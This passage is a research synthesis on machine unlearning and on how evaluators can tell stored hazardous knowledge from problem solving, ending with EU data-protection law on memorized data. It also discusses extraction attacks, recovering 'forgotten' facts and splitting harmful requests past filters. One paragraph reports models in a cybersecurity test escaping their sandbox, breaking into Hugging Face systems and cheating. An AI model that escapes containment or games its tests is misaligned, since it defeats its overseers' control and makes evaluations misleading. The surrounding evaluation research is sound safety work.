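| | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| | Target and cheapest cut | 0.700 | 90.0% | 71.2% |

A path scores 1, the maximum, if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact has fallen. Gemma's perfect score is therefore worthless, because the model had also lost every nearby fact and failed the whole reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this collapse, and for all five methods on both models, it weakened the paths more than removing the target alone did.

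Cutting can only block the paths the search finds. The researchers built a map of the characters' relationships from the books and found 2,794 valid paths in it that Gemma could use. When they searched the model itself, they found 1,376. These included at least one path for 93% of the targets, but one missed path can be enough to recover a fact. Removing more facts at once also made the method less effective. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and the researchers suspect missed paths were part of the reason.

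The score also comes from multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, so it does not show whether those facts are gone or only hidden. A little further training has brought back knowledge that earlier unlearning methods appeared to remove.

### Indirect questions

A removed fact can also affect answers that don't mention it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, use the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. After unlearning, a model may fail to name his country but still be able to identify it as European. To do so, it probably has to use the fact it seemed to have lost.

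Researchers call questions that combine several facts *multi-hop* questions. Earlier tests mostly used simple chains like this one. *GONE* (2026), for example, builds two- and three-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Qian and colleagues added five other patterns, including ruling out alternatives until one is left and reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not happen. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

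The table shows how much of its original accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost on each kind of question. A score of 100 would mean it could no longer answer any questions of that kind.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

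NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions, but the model kept nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when it had to reason backwards. Some methods even made the model better at certain indirect questions. No single kind of question was hardest for every method, so a developer who tests only one or two kinds could easily miss removed facts that the model can still work out.

Some of these scores may exaggerate the leakage. A question that rules out alternatives gives the model information, and even a model that had never learned the fact might sometimes choose correctly. A fair comparison would need a model trained without the fact, as tests of memorization do.

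Qian and colleagues then tried to bring back facts that the models had apparently forgotten. They stored the weights less precisely, which people often do to save memory. This restored 86% of the direct answers and 89% of the multi-hop answers that gradient ascent had removed from Llama. One newer method, PALU, resisted recovery much better, but it halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. RMU preserved 99% of that score but removed little. None of the six methods removed the facts, resisted recovery and preserved the model's reasoning all at once.

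### Forgotten facts in written reasoning

Many recent models write out a *reasoning trace*, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A removed fact can appear in this trace as well as in the answer. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) explains that forgotten information left in the trace can also lead the model back to the removed answer. For example, a model might work out Marta's diagnosis in its trace and then refuse to state it in its answer, or it might use the trace to give the diagnosis after all.

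*R-TOFU* (2025) introduced the first unlearning test for reasoning models, using invented authors and their biographies. It found knowledge in the models' reasoning traces that tests of the final answers had missed. A model made to skip or shorten its trace could still give content it was supposed to have forgotten.

Removing facts from a model's reasoning trace can also destroy the reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) adapts RMU to scramble the model's activations on the reasoning steps as well as on the answer. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested this method on the invented authors and found no leaks in the answers and almost none in the traces. But on at least 95% of questions about the forgotten authors, the model produced meaningless or repetitive text and often never reached an answer. Older methods kept the text readable but leaked forgotten facts in at least 32% of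 the answers.

Maccoby and Wang's own method does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. When it detects a forgotten fact, the software cuts the trace at that point and adds a learned signal that steers the model towards an "I don't know" response. No answer leaked a forgotten fact, even when the researchers asked indirect questions that combined several facts. Responses to questions about the forgotten authors took only 5.9% longer.

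This method controls what users see, so it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. The classifier also has to learn from the facts it blocks, so a company that promised to delete Marta's diagnosis would have to train the classifier on it. The researchers acknowledge that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to catch. One sentence might mention Marta's membership and another the association's entry rule, and neither would reveal her diagnosis by itself.

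Li, Chen and Ding warn that if a model consistently refuses to discuss a fact it was trained to forget, an outsider may guess that someone asked for its removal. Their method instead trains the model to prefer an invented answer, with coherent reasoning that leads to it. This hides the deletion better, but it would be a poor way to protect Marta because the model might give her a false diagnosis.

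A leak in a trace also does not show how much a method has failed to remove. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught a model distinctive phrases about 60 invented authors and then applied NPO to its answers. Given the first six tokens of each phrase, the model produced the full phrase in 60% of its answers and 83% of its traces. The difference may not be memory that a test of the answers would miss, because the rate in the answers changed with the text of the trace even when the weights stayed the same. Replacing each trace with a short neutral sentence lowered that rate to 37% in this training run and raised it to 100% in a second run.

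They conclude that the gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. This is a sound objection to using the gap as a measurement, but a less convincing reason to doubt that the model stored the phrases. The prompt supplied only the opening of each invented phrase, so the rest almost certainly came from the weights. The replacement experiment shows that the text before an answer can strongly affect whether the model produces information it has stored.

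### Removing a skill

A developer could try to remove a model's ability to draw a conclusion instead of finding every fact that supports it. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had been trained on school mathematics through reinforcement learning, and tried to make it worse at geometry, number theory, and counting and probability while preserving its other mathematical skills.

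Their method compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. It selects the weight matrices that the training changed in unusual directions and that affect performance on the target problems, then applies gradient ascent only to those matrices. The table compares this with applying gradient ascent to every weight at the same strength.

| Problems solved | Before | Selected matrices | All weights |
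|---|---|---|---|
| Target subjects (of 150) | 45 | 37 | 22 |
| Other mathematics (of 200) | 77 | 76 | 56 |
| School word problems (of 256) | 188 | 190 | 172 |

The selective edit did almost no damage elsewhere, but the model still solved 37 of the 45 target problems it could solve before. The base model had solved 34 before the later training, so the edit mostly reversed what that training had added. A stronger version brought the target score down to 28, but the model also solved six fewer problems in each of the other two groups. Changing all the weights slightly more than in the table left the model able to solve only 13 of the 256 word problems.

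This is some evidence that developers can weaken one kind of reasoning without weakening all reasoning. It falls far short of making a model unable to reason about a hazardous subject, especially since the targeted school topics have fairly distinct methods. But planning a dangerous experiment probably requires many of the same skills as planning a safe one.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

All these methods act on the weights, but a user can put missing knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and argue that no unlearning method can prevent it. Unlearning can at best produce a model identical to one that never saw the material, and even that model can reason about a concept once a user has described it, as in their tiger example.

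The argument applies only when the developer wants to stop the model from doing something, such as helping to make a weapon. It does not apply when the goal is privacy in the original sense of removing the influence of a person's records. A model that repeats a diagnosis someone typed into the prompt has not leaked it from the patient's records.

The argument is correct about what unlearning can guarantee, but how much it matters depends on what the user has to supply. The danger is greatest when the model can work out the rest from a short, harmless-looking hint, like the one-sentence definition of a tiger.

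Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They doubt that filters will be enough, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context and an attacker can split a task into innocent-looking parts. Training the model to treat a subject as forbidden can also help an attacker, who can learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

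### Hints scattered through training

The missing information can also reach the model through its training data, in pieces too small for anyone to notice. *Connecting the Dots* describes an experiment in which models learned only distances from an unnamed city. GPT-3.5 later gave the city's real name 56% of the time on average. The researchers used five hidden cities and about 5,000 statements for each.

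A minimum cut would be of little use here, even though no single statement implies the answer. Three accurate distances are usually enough to locate a point on a map, so a developer could delete almost all of the 5,000 statements and still leave enough to identify Paris. In another task, the training data consisted of individual coin flips, and the researchers could usually tell from a model's answers whether its coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence. The model learned the coin's bias from the pattern across the flips, and no particular flip was essential.

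The models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and did not let the models reason in writing. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training instead of remembering the examples and combining them when asked. A developer who checks the training data for explicit statements of a dangerous fact would find nothing to remove, but the model might have learned the fact anyway.

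In 2024, the researchers thought that models were unlikely to work out dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex reasoning. That judgement may not hold for today's far more capable models, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. The experiments used training sets designed to contain the hints. In ordinary training data, the hints would be mixed with far more irrelevant text, but might also appear in more varied forms, which could help a model learn from them.

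### From family trees to hazardous science

These results apply most directly to private facts about people. Any derivation of Marta's diagnosis from stored facts has to use at least one fact about Marta. If the developer removes everything the model stores about her, no such derivation is possible, and few users will miss the information, but finding all of it is difficult.

A hazardous scientific fact is harder to remove without losing useful knowledge, because a model can work it out from chemistry and biology that students, doctors and engineers use every day. Wang and colleagues' method uses the model's confidence in a fact to measure how much is lost by removing it, which is reasonable for the relatives of fictional wizards. In science, a model may be equally confident of a basic law and a useless detail, so a developer would also have to estimate how much people need each fact. Even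 then, the least damaging removal might take out too much useful knowledge.

Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts and rules either. Scientists reason by analogy, calculate, and make estimates that they later correct by experiment, and none of this is easy to write as rules like the one about husbands and fathers. A developer could therefore show that a particular search found no remaining path to a removed fact, but could not prove that none exists. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to explicit facts and exclude harmful behaviour.

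Family trees make reconstruction look too easy in one respect, because inferring that Camila has a child takes a single step, while a dangerous project may involve many steps that all have to be right. If a model had a 90% chance of deriving each of 20 missing steps correctly, and the errors were independent, it would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. An attacker without expertise might not be able to tell which steps were wrong. Removing facts could therefore make a dangerous project considerably less reliable, even if the model could work out any one of them.

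Some studies come closer to the hazardous case. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* applies its method to the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with 230 unsafe reasoning traces that models wrote in response to harmful requests, and they describe cases where the final answer looked safe but the trace still contained the unsafe reasoning. These studies confirm that leaks through reasoning traces are not limited to facts about invented authors. They do not measure how often a model can rebuild a removed hazardous fact from the ordinary science it retains, which a developer would need to know before relying on removal.

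## Testing whether a dangerous capability rests on stored knowledge or on problem solving

Removing hazardous facts helps a developer less if the model can work them out than if it needs to have stored them. Most tests of dangerous capabilities can't distinguish these cases, because they measure whether a model succeeded without tracing where its answer came from.

### Knowledge questions and laboratory problems

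*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, sorts biosecurity tests into those that measure knowledge, those that measure refusal, and trials of whether a model improves people's performance.

WMDP, the multiple-choice test that many unlearning studies use, mainly measures knowledge. Amazon used it this way in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and separately tested the model's ability to write long laboratory plans. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps. Some of WMDP's computer security questions also test problem solving, because they ask the model to interpret program code, which a good programmer can do without having seen that code before.

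Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to get closer to laboratory work. Its questions cover practical methods and why experiments fail, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. In the format its developers recommend, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, compared with 25% on WMDP.

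*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a frontier model scored 43.8% on this kind of troubleshooting, while human experts scored 22.1%. Models that anyone can download have since done better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for thirteen of these open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the VCT. Six scored above 50%, including Reflection AI's own Beam at 52%, while experts scored 21.1%.

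A high score on the VCT does not prove that a model is solving problems. If many laboratories have had the same experiment fail and discussed it online, the model may have stored the remedy. A low score is also ambiguous, because Reflection AI counted refusals on this test as wrong answers. On another biology test, where the company counted refusals separately, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and excluding them raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%.

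Comparing tasks that have a published method with tasks that don't gives a better clue. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three computer-based biology tasks. Two had published protocols, and some agents got perfect scores on those. Agents did worst on the third, which had no published method. Human experts averaged 33% and 20% on the two documented tasks and 22% on the undocumented one, so it was not unusually hard for people.

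This suggests the agents relied on published methods, though they may have looked some of them up, since two of the tasks allowed web search. But the agents that attempted the undocumented task outperformed the median expert, which would be hard to do by repeating published methods. The results for that task also exclude three of the strongest models, which refused it every time.

### Trials with people

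Testing a model by itself leaves out the person who has to use its answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training and a short course on using models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

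The main measure was whether people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even this gap could be due to chance.

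The trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later combined all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect therefore looks unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

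Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why high test scores did not lead to much more success in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes, and on one task they often recommended the wrong materials.

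Studies of computer-based tasks have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models can let people with limited biology training perform as well as experts or better. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. But someone who can write a good protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

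People may fail to write a good plan even with a strong model. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory project. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, both of which had beaten the experts' VCT score by about 30 percentage points. Of the 20 plans, 17 scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group without a model. It was also very small, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

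These trials measure uplift, which is closer to the actual danger than a test score is. But a novice benefits both when the model recalls a standard protocol and when it diagnoses a fault by reasoning, and the trials don't show which kind of help produced the uplift.

### Known and unknown software flaws

Computer security makes the distinction easier to test, because a model that finds a previously unknown flaw can't have memorized a description of it. However, many security benchmarks test whether models can reproduce flaws that are already public. The model's training data may have included the announcement, the fix or even a working attack.

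By 2026, there was strong evidence that models can find unknown flaws too. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) review this evidence and conclude that by October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. In 2026, independent firms assessed 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them. Some were in code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years. Within months, open-weight models were finding such flaws too. In October 2026, a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro reported flaws in one company's code, and 94.5% of them turned out to be real.

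These percentages measure precision. Nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed, so their recall is unknown.

A flaw missing from a benchmark's answer key may already be public, so a model could have stored it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes agents that found real flaws outside the benchmark's list. The researchers separated the flaws that were already public from those that nobody had reported. At least one of the unreported flaws was in ComfyUI, a popular tool for generating images and other media. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests agents on known flaws, but its agents also found two unknown ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them.

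Finding a previously unknown software flaw is good evidence of generalization, but a model may still use a lot of stored knowledge. Programmers repeat the same kinds of mistakes, and a model trained on thousands of reports of past flaws has learned where such mistakes tend to occur.

### Biological models without viral data

Specialized biology models trained without viral data keep some of their ability on viruses, so they can do more than recall what they have stored.

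Maiwald and colleagues measured this with their filtered and unfiltered protein models, which had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. In one test, the models predicted how changes to a protein affect it. Larger models did better. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins, they improved only about 36% as much, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. So some of what a model learns from other proteins probably carries over to viral proteins it wasn't trained on, but filtering removed most of the benefit of size on those proteins.

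The filter also affected some viruses much more than others, so an evaluator who reported only the average could miss those it barely affected. In the largest filtered model, a single virus family accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. On some other families, the model predicted the effects of changes almost as well as if it had trained on them.

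*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data also excluded many viruses. The researchers trained a simple program to predict a harmful property of some of the excluded viruses from the numbers inside Evo 2. Its predictions correlated with the measured values at up to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers concluded that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering.

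The result does not fully support that conclusion. The simple program learned from labelled examples of viruses, so some of the knowledge may have come from those examples rather than from Evo 2. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also warns that some tests on biological sequences are easy to pass using basic features, such as a sequence's length or composition. Evo 2 may have represented such features well without having learned anything specific about the missing viruses. Maiwald and colleagues could draw firmer conclusions because they had a matching model trained on the missing data.

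### A test with two factors

An evaluator could use matching models of this kind to test any dangerous capability. One model trains on the hazardous facts and an otherwise identical one trains without them, as in the pair O'Brien and colleagues have already built. Both would attempt the same tasks, first without documents (closed-book) and then, from a fresh start, with documents that contain the facts (open-book).

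Here are invented scores for two models, A and B, on 100 tasks where guessing would score about zero:

| Version of the model | A, closed-book | A, open-book | B, closed-book | B, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the facts | 70 | 74 | 70 | 73 |
| Trained without the facts | 12 | 69 | 63 | 67 |

An ordinary closed-book test would give both models a score of 70 and make them look equally dangerous for the same reason. The filtered versions show that the reasons differ. Without documents, removing the facts costs model A 58 points and model B only 7. With documents, it costs them 5 and 6 points. The evaluator can subtract the open-book loss from the closed-book loss to see how much the model depends on having the facts in its weights:

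- Model A: (70 − 12) − (74 − 69) = 53
- Model B: (70 − 63) − (73 − 67) = 1

Model A's capability rests on stored knowledge. The model must also be good at using the facts, because the documents helped its filtered version so much. Filtering would therefore protect only against an attacker who doesn't have the documents and can't find them with a search tool.

Model B can solve most of the tasks without the hazardous facts, perhaps by deriving them from ordinary science or by using methods that don't require them. Filtering out those facts would do little, so the developer would have to rely on other measures, such as monitoring how the model is used or restricting who can use it.

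Model B's scores may also be explained by the filter missing the facts. The evaluator should ask both versions direct questions about those facts. If the filtered version fails these questions but still solves the tasks, problem solving is the more likely explanation. If it answers them correctly, the evaluator can't yet tell whether the model stored the facts or worked them out.

If the filtered version instead scored 12 without documents and only 20 with them, the documents might be incomplete, or the filter might have removed background knowledge the model needs to understand them. If the unfiltered version also scored 12 without documents but 70 with them, the facts in its weights would be of little use, and the danger would come mainly from its ability to use what an attacker supplies.

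The number of tasks matters too. If the errors of the two versions are independent, the standard error of model B's 7-point loss is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. The loss could therefore easily be due to chance, whereas a loss of 58 points could not. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 2 points. Comparing the two versions task by task would usually reduce it further.

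The main obstacle is the cost of training a frontier model twice to run the test. Training a smaller pair is cheaper, but a large model may be able to solve problems that a small one can't. Unlearning could replace the second training run, but if it only hides the facts without removing them, the evaluator could mistake stored knowledge for problem solving.

### Four checks without a twin

**New tasks.** A test is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Suppose this is true of 30 out of 100 questions, and a model gets 90% of those right but only 40% of the others. It scores 55% overall, 15 percentage points higher than on the questions it had not seen. Memorized answers can still be harmful, because an attacker can get them from the model. But WMDP's questions are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, so memorizing their answers is little evidence that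 a model knows the dangerous facts.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing tasks after the model's training data ends, or by using material that was never online. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) introduced a troubleshooting test based on experts' unpublished protocols. However, a model that has never seen a question may still have memorized the fact needed to answer it, so success on new tasks does not prove that it solved a problem. A lower score on new tasks is also ambiguous, because they may be harder than the old ones. Giving both sets to human experts would help show whether they are.

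A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat. Doing so took considerable problem solving, but their scores on the original tasks would have been misleading. Evaluators therefore need to check both when the tasks were written and what the model did during the test.

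**Altered tasks.** *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as adding numbers in base 9 instead of base 10 and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and the other models often did better than chance but much worse than on the usual versions, which suggests that they relied partly on methods tied to those versions. People would probably find base 9 harder too, so a drop in performance does not mean that the model had memorized the answers to the original problems.

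Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, applied the same idea to computer security. They collected 132 publicly known software flaws that let people do things they should not be able to do, such as act as an administrator. They rebuilt the vulnerable programs, changing the names, web addresses and other details that might identify the software. The best of six agent systems found the flaw in only 23.11% of its attempts.

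For 20 of the flaws, the researchers also restored the software's identity without revealing the flaw. The success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. On one program, the agents went from succeeding in 2 of 12 attempts to succeeding in all 12. A test that leaves the names in may therefore greatly overstate how well agents would do on unfamiliar software.

Not all of that difference comes from memorized flaws, because knowing the name also lets a model use general knowledge of how the program works, as a human expert would. With the names visible, agents referred to some prior knowledge of the software in 31.3% of attempts, and to knowledge of its flaws in 24.2%. They may also have used knowledge they never wrote down. Seeing the name sometimes led an agent to look for an old flaw and miss the one it was supposed to find. The researchers chose the 20 flaws to include a mix of successes and failures,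 so the doubling may not apply to security tests in general.

If a model does much better on dangerous tasks when it has more time to think, it may be solving them step by step. But extra reasoning can also help a model find a stored fact, as it did when Elhelo, Globerson and Geva disabled parts of a model. An evaluator could check for this by measuring how much extra reasoning helps on simple factual questions. If it raised the score from 60% to 65% on those questions but from 40% to 70% on the tasks, better access to single facts would probably not explain the whole improvement on the tasks. It might still explain some of it, since a task may need several facts at once.

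A lack of improvement is equally hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that none of their systems had found, raising the limits from 20 minutes and $5 to 60 minutes and $50 and adding two newer OpenAI models. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, and 5 of those finished within the original limits. The agents may have been stuck on the wrong idea, which more time would not fix. One spent an hour and $27.62 on unproductive hypotheses. Providers' safeguards also blocked 21 attempts, including every attempt by GPT-6 Astra.

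**Searching the training data.** An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for the answer to each task, including paraphrases and translations. If the answer is there, the model could have stored it, but may also have been able to work it out. A failed search is better evidence of problem solving, though a search can miss unusual wording or text inside images. The training data may also contain hints that together imply the answer, as in the experiment where models identified Paris from its distances to other cities.

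Developers seldom let outsiders see their training data, though the data for a few open models, such as OLMo, is public. For other models, an evaluator can search the public web for the answer. Finding it shows that the developer could have collected it, but not that it did. The search also misses private or licensed data and pages that have since disappeared.

### What outsiders can conclude

An outside evaluator usually has neither a filtered twin nor the training data, but can still supply or withhold documents. This gives only the top row of the table, where models A and B look almost the same. The evaluator would learn that both can do the tasks without help, but not whether they depend on stored facts. If a model failed without documents and succeeded with them, the evaluator could conclude that it had not done the tasks from its weights alone and that the documents made the difference.

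New and altered tasks can narrow the explanation further. If a model finds flaws that nobody had reported, or solves problems based on unpublished experiments, it can do more than repeat known answers. Evaluators can draw this conclusion without access to the weights or training data, but they still won't know how much worse the model would be without its stored knowledge of the subject, so they can't predict how well filtering would work.

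Failure is harder to interpret than success. The model may have refused, the evaluator may have used poor prompts, or the company may have blocked the request before it reached the model. Some of the strongest models refuse hazardous tasks, so an outsider who tests them with their safeguards on may learn more about the safeguards than about the capability. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using harmless tasks that need similar skills, but they must then show that success on those tasks predicts success on the dangerous ones.

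A useful report would therefore include more than a score. CSIS recommends stating the harmful outcome, the kind of attacker, what that attacker already has, which obstacle the model removes, and which remain. To help readers judge where the capability comes from, the evaluator should also state when the training data ended, when the facts needed for the tasks became public, and which documents and tools the model had. The report should also give the model's reasoning setting, the number of attempts, the score expected from guessing, and the number of refusals.

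Evaluators should then state which explanations the evidence leaves open. Suppose a model with no documents or search tool solved 63 of 100 tasks that experts had based on unpublished experiments, and 60 after the evaluators changed the names. The evaluators could report that the model probably did not depend on memorized solutions to those tasks. If they had not compared it with a similar model trained without material on the subject, they should add that they don't know how much it depended on stored facts about that subject.

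Publishing the tasks would let others check the result, but it could help attackers and would contaminate future tests. For hazardous subjects, it is usually better for evaluators to publish only the method and overall scores and let trusted outsiders inspect the tasks privately, even though this makes errors harder for the public to detect.

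## What data protection law, copyright law and AI safety policy do with the distinction

European data protection and copyright law treat a model differently depending on whether it has stored something. AI safety policy mostly does not, because companies and regulators set its thresholds by what a model enables people to do.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers *personal data*, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal basis, and people can ask an organization to show, correct or erase what it holds about them. If a model's weights legally count as containing Marta's phone number, she could make those requests about the model itself. A hospital that only stored a copy of the model would also be processing her data.

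In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. Its first argument is based on how models handle text. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights reflect how often "ller" follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about anyone called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or thing, and a token does not.

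Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. The authority doubts that extraction attacks meet this standard. Nasr and colleagues reported an attack on ChatGPT that cost about $200, but the authority objects that this covers only the queries, not the expertise or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

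The argument about tokens is too broad, because it would also apply to a letter saved on a disk. The saved letter consists of pieces that mean nothing separately, but it is still a letter because the computer can put them back in order. Patterns of German can explain why "ller" follows "Mü", but not how a model completes an arbitrary phone number. The authority rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores all of the training data, but Marta only needs to worry about her own letter. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) describes the prompt as the key. On that view, the answer depends on how likely people are to enter the right prompt in a particular application.

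The argument about effort was stronger, at least in 2024, but researchers have since recovered three-quarters of a novel from a commercial model for $2.44. As the authority points out, it can still be hard to check whether an extracted detail is real. But someone who already knows Marta can check her phone number by calling it.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator had requested, states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

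1. someone extracts personal data about the people whose data trained the model;
2. someone obtains such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The company has to supply the evidence. A model built to give out personal data it was trained on, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot pass.

This leaves regulators a lot of discretion. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and predicts that national authorities will diverge. In 2025, Germany's federal regulator held a consultation on personal data in AI models that took the opinion as its starting point (BfDI, 2025).

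Both parts of the Board's test concern people whose data was used to train the model, so it is largely a test for memorization. The Board recognizes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about other people. A model that stores no facts about Marta could pass the test and still deduce her diagnosis from her posts. The GDPR would then apply to what people do with her posts and the model's answer, but not to the weights.

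Memorization also affects whether a violation during training has legal consequences for companies that later use the model. In the Hamburg authority's view, a company that uses someone else's model is never responsible for how the developer trained it. The Board's answer depends on whether the weights still contain personal data. If they do, regulators should consider whether the company using the model checked how the developer had obtained the data. If the developer has made the model anonymous, and using it involves no personal data, the earlier violation should not affect its use.

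### What erasure could mean

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Under the Hamburg authority's view, Marta could ask a company to correct or delete a chatbot's answer about her, but she could not demand anything about the weights. Under the Board's view, a model that would output her letter contains her personal data, so her right to erasure could also apply to the weights.

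The developer could retrain the model without the letter, apply an unlearning method or block the letter in outputs. Retraining for every request would be extremely expensive, unlearning may only hide the text, and blocking leaves it in the model. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case involving X, whose chatbot Grok trains on users' posts. European authorities made the company delete data it had processed illegally between May and August 2024, but data already built into trained models could not be removed.

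A pending change to EU law would allow blocking as a fallback. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, developers could train on sensitive data, such as health records, only if it had ended up in the training data incidentally. They would have to delete any such data they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier draft, which Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, gave re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort.

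This compromise works better for text stored word for word than for a diagnosis, because a filter can miss a diagnosis that the model rewords. The fallback also seems to assume that the company controls access to the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives the stored data to everyone who downloads them, so it is hard to see how that developer could meet the condition about third parties.

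The Council also wants the GDPR to state that developers may train on personal data without consent if they have a *legitimate interest* that people's interests do not outweigh. In April, its presidency had proposed dropping this clause. Its note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that regulators already accepted legitimate interest as a basis, and that an unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to apply to AI models. The difficulty comes partly from memorization, because a person might not object until after the model has stored their data. The October text restored the clause and kept a right to object. The campaign group noyb attacked it as "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

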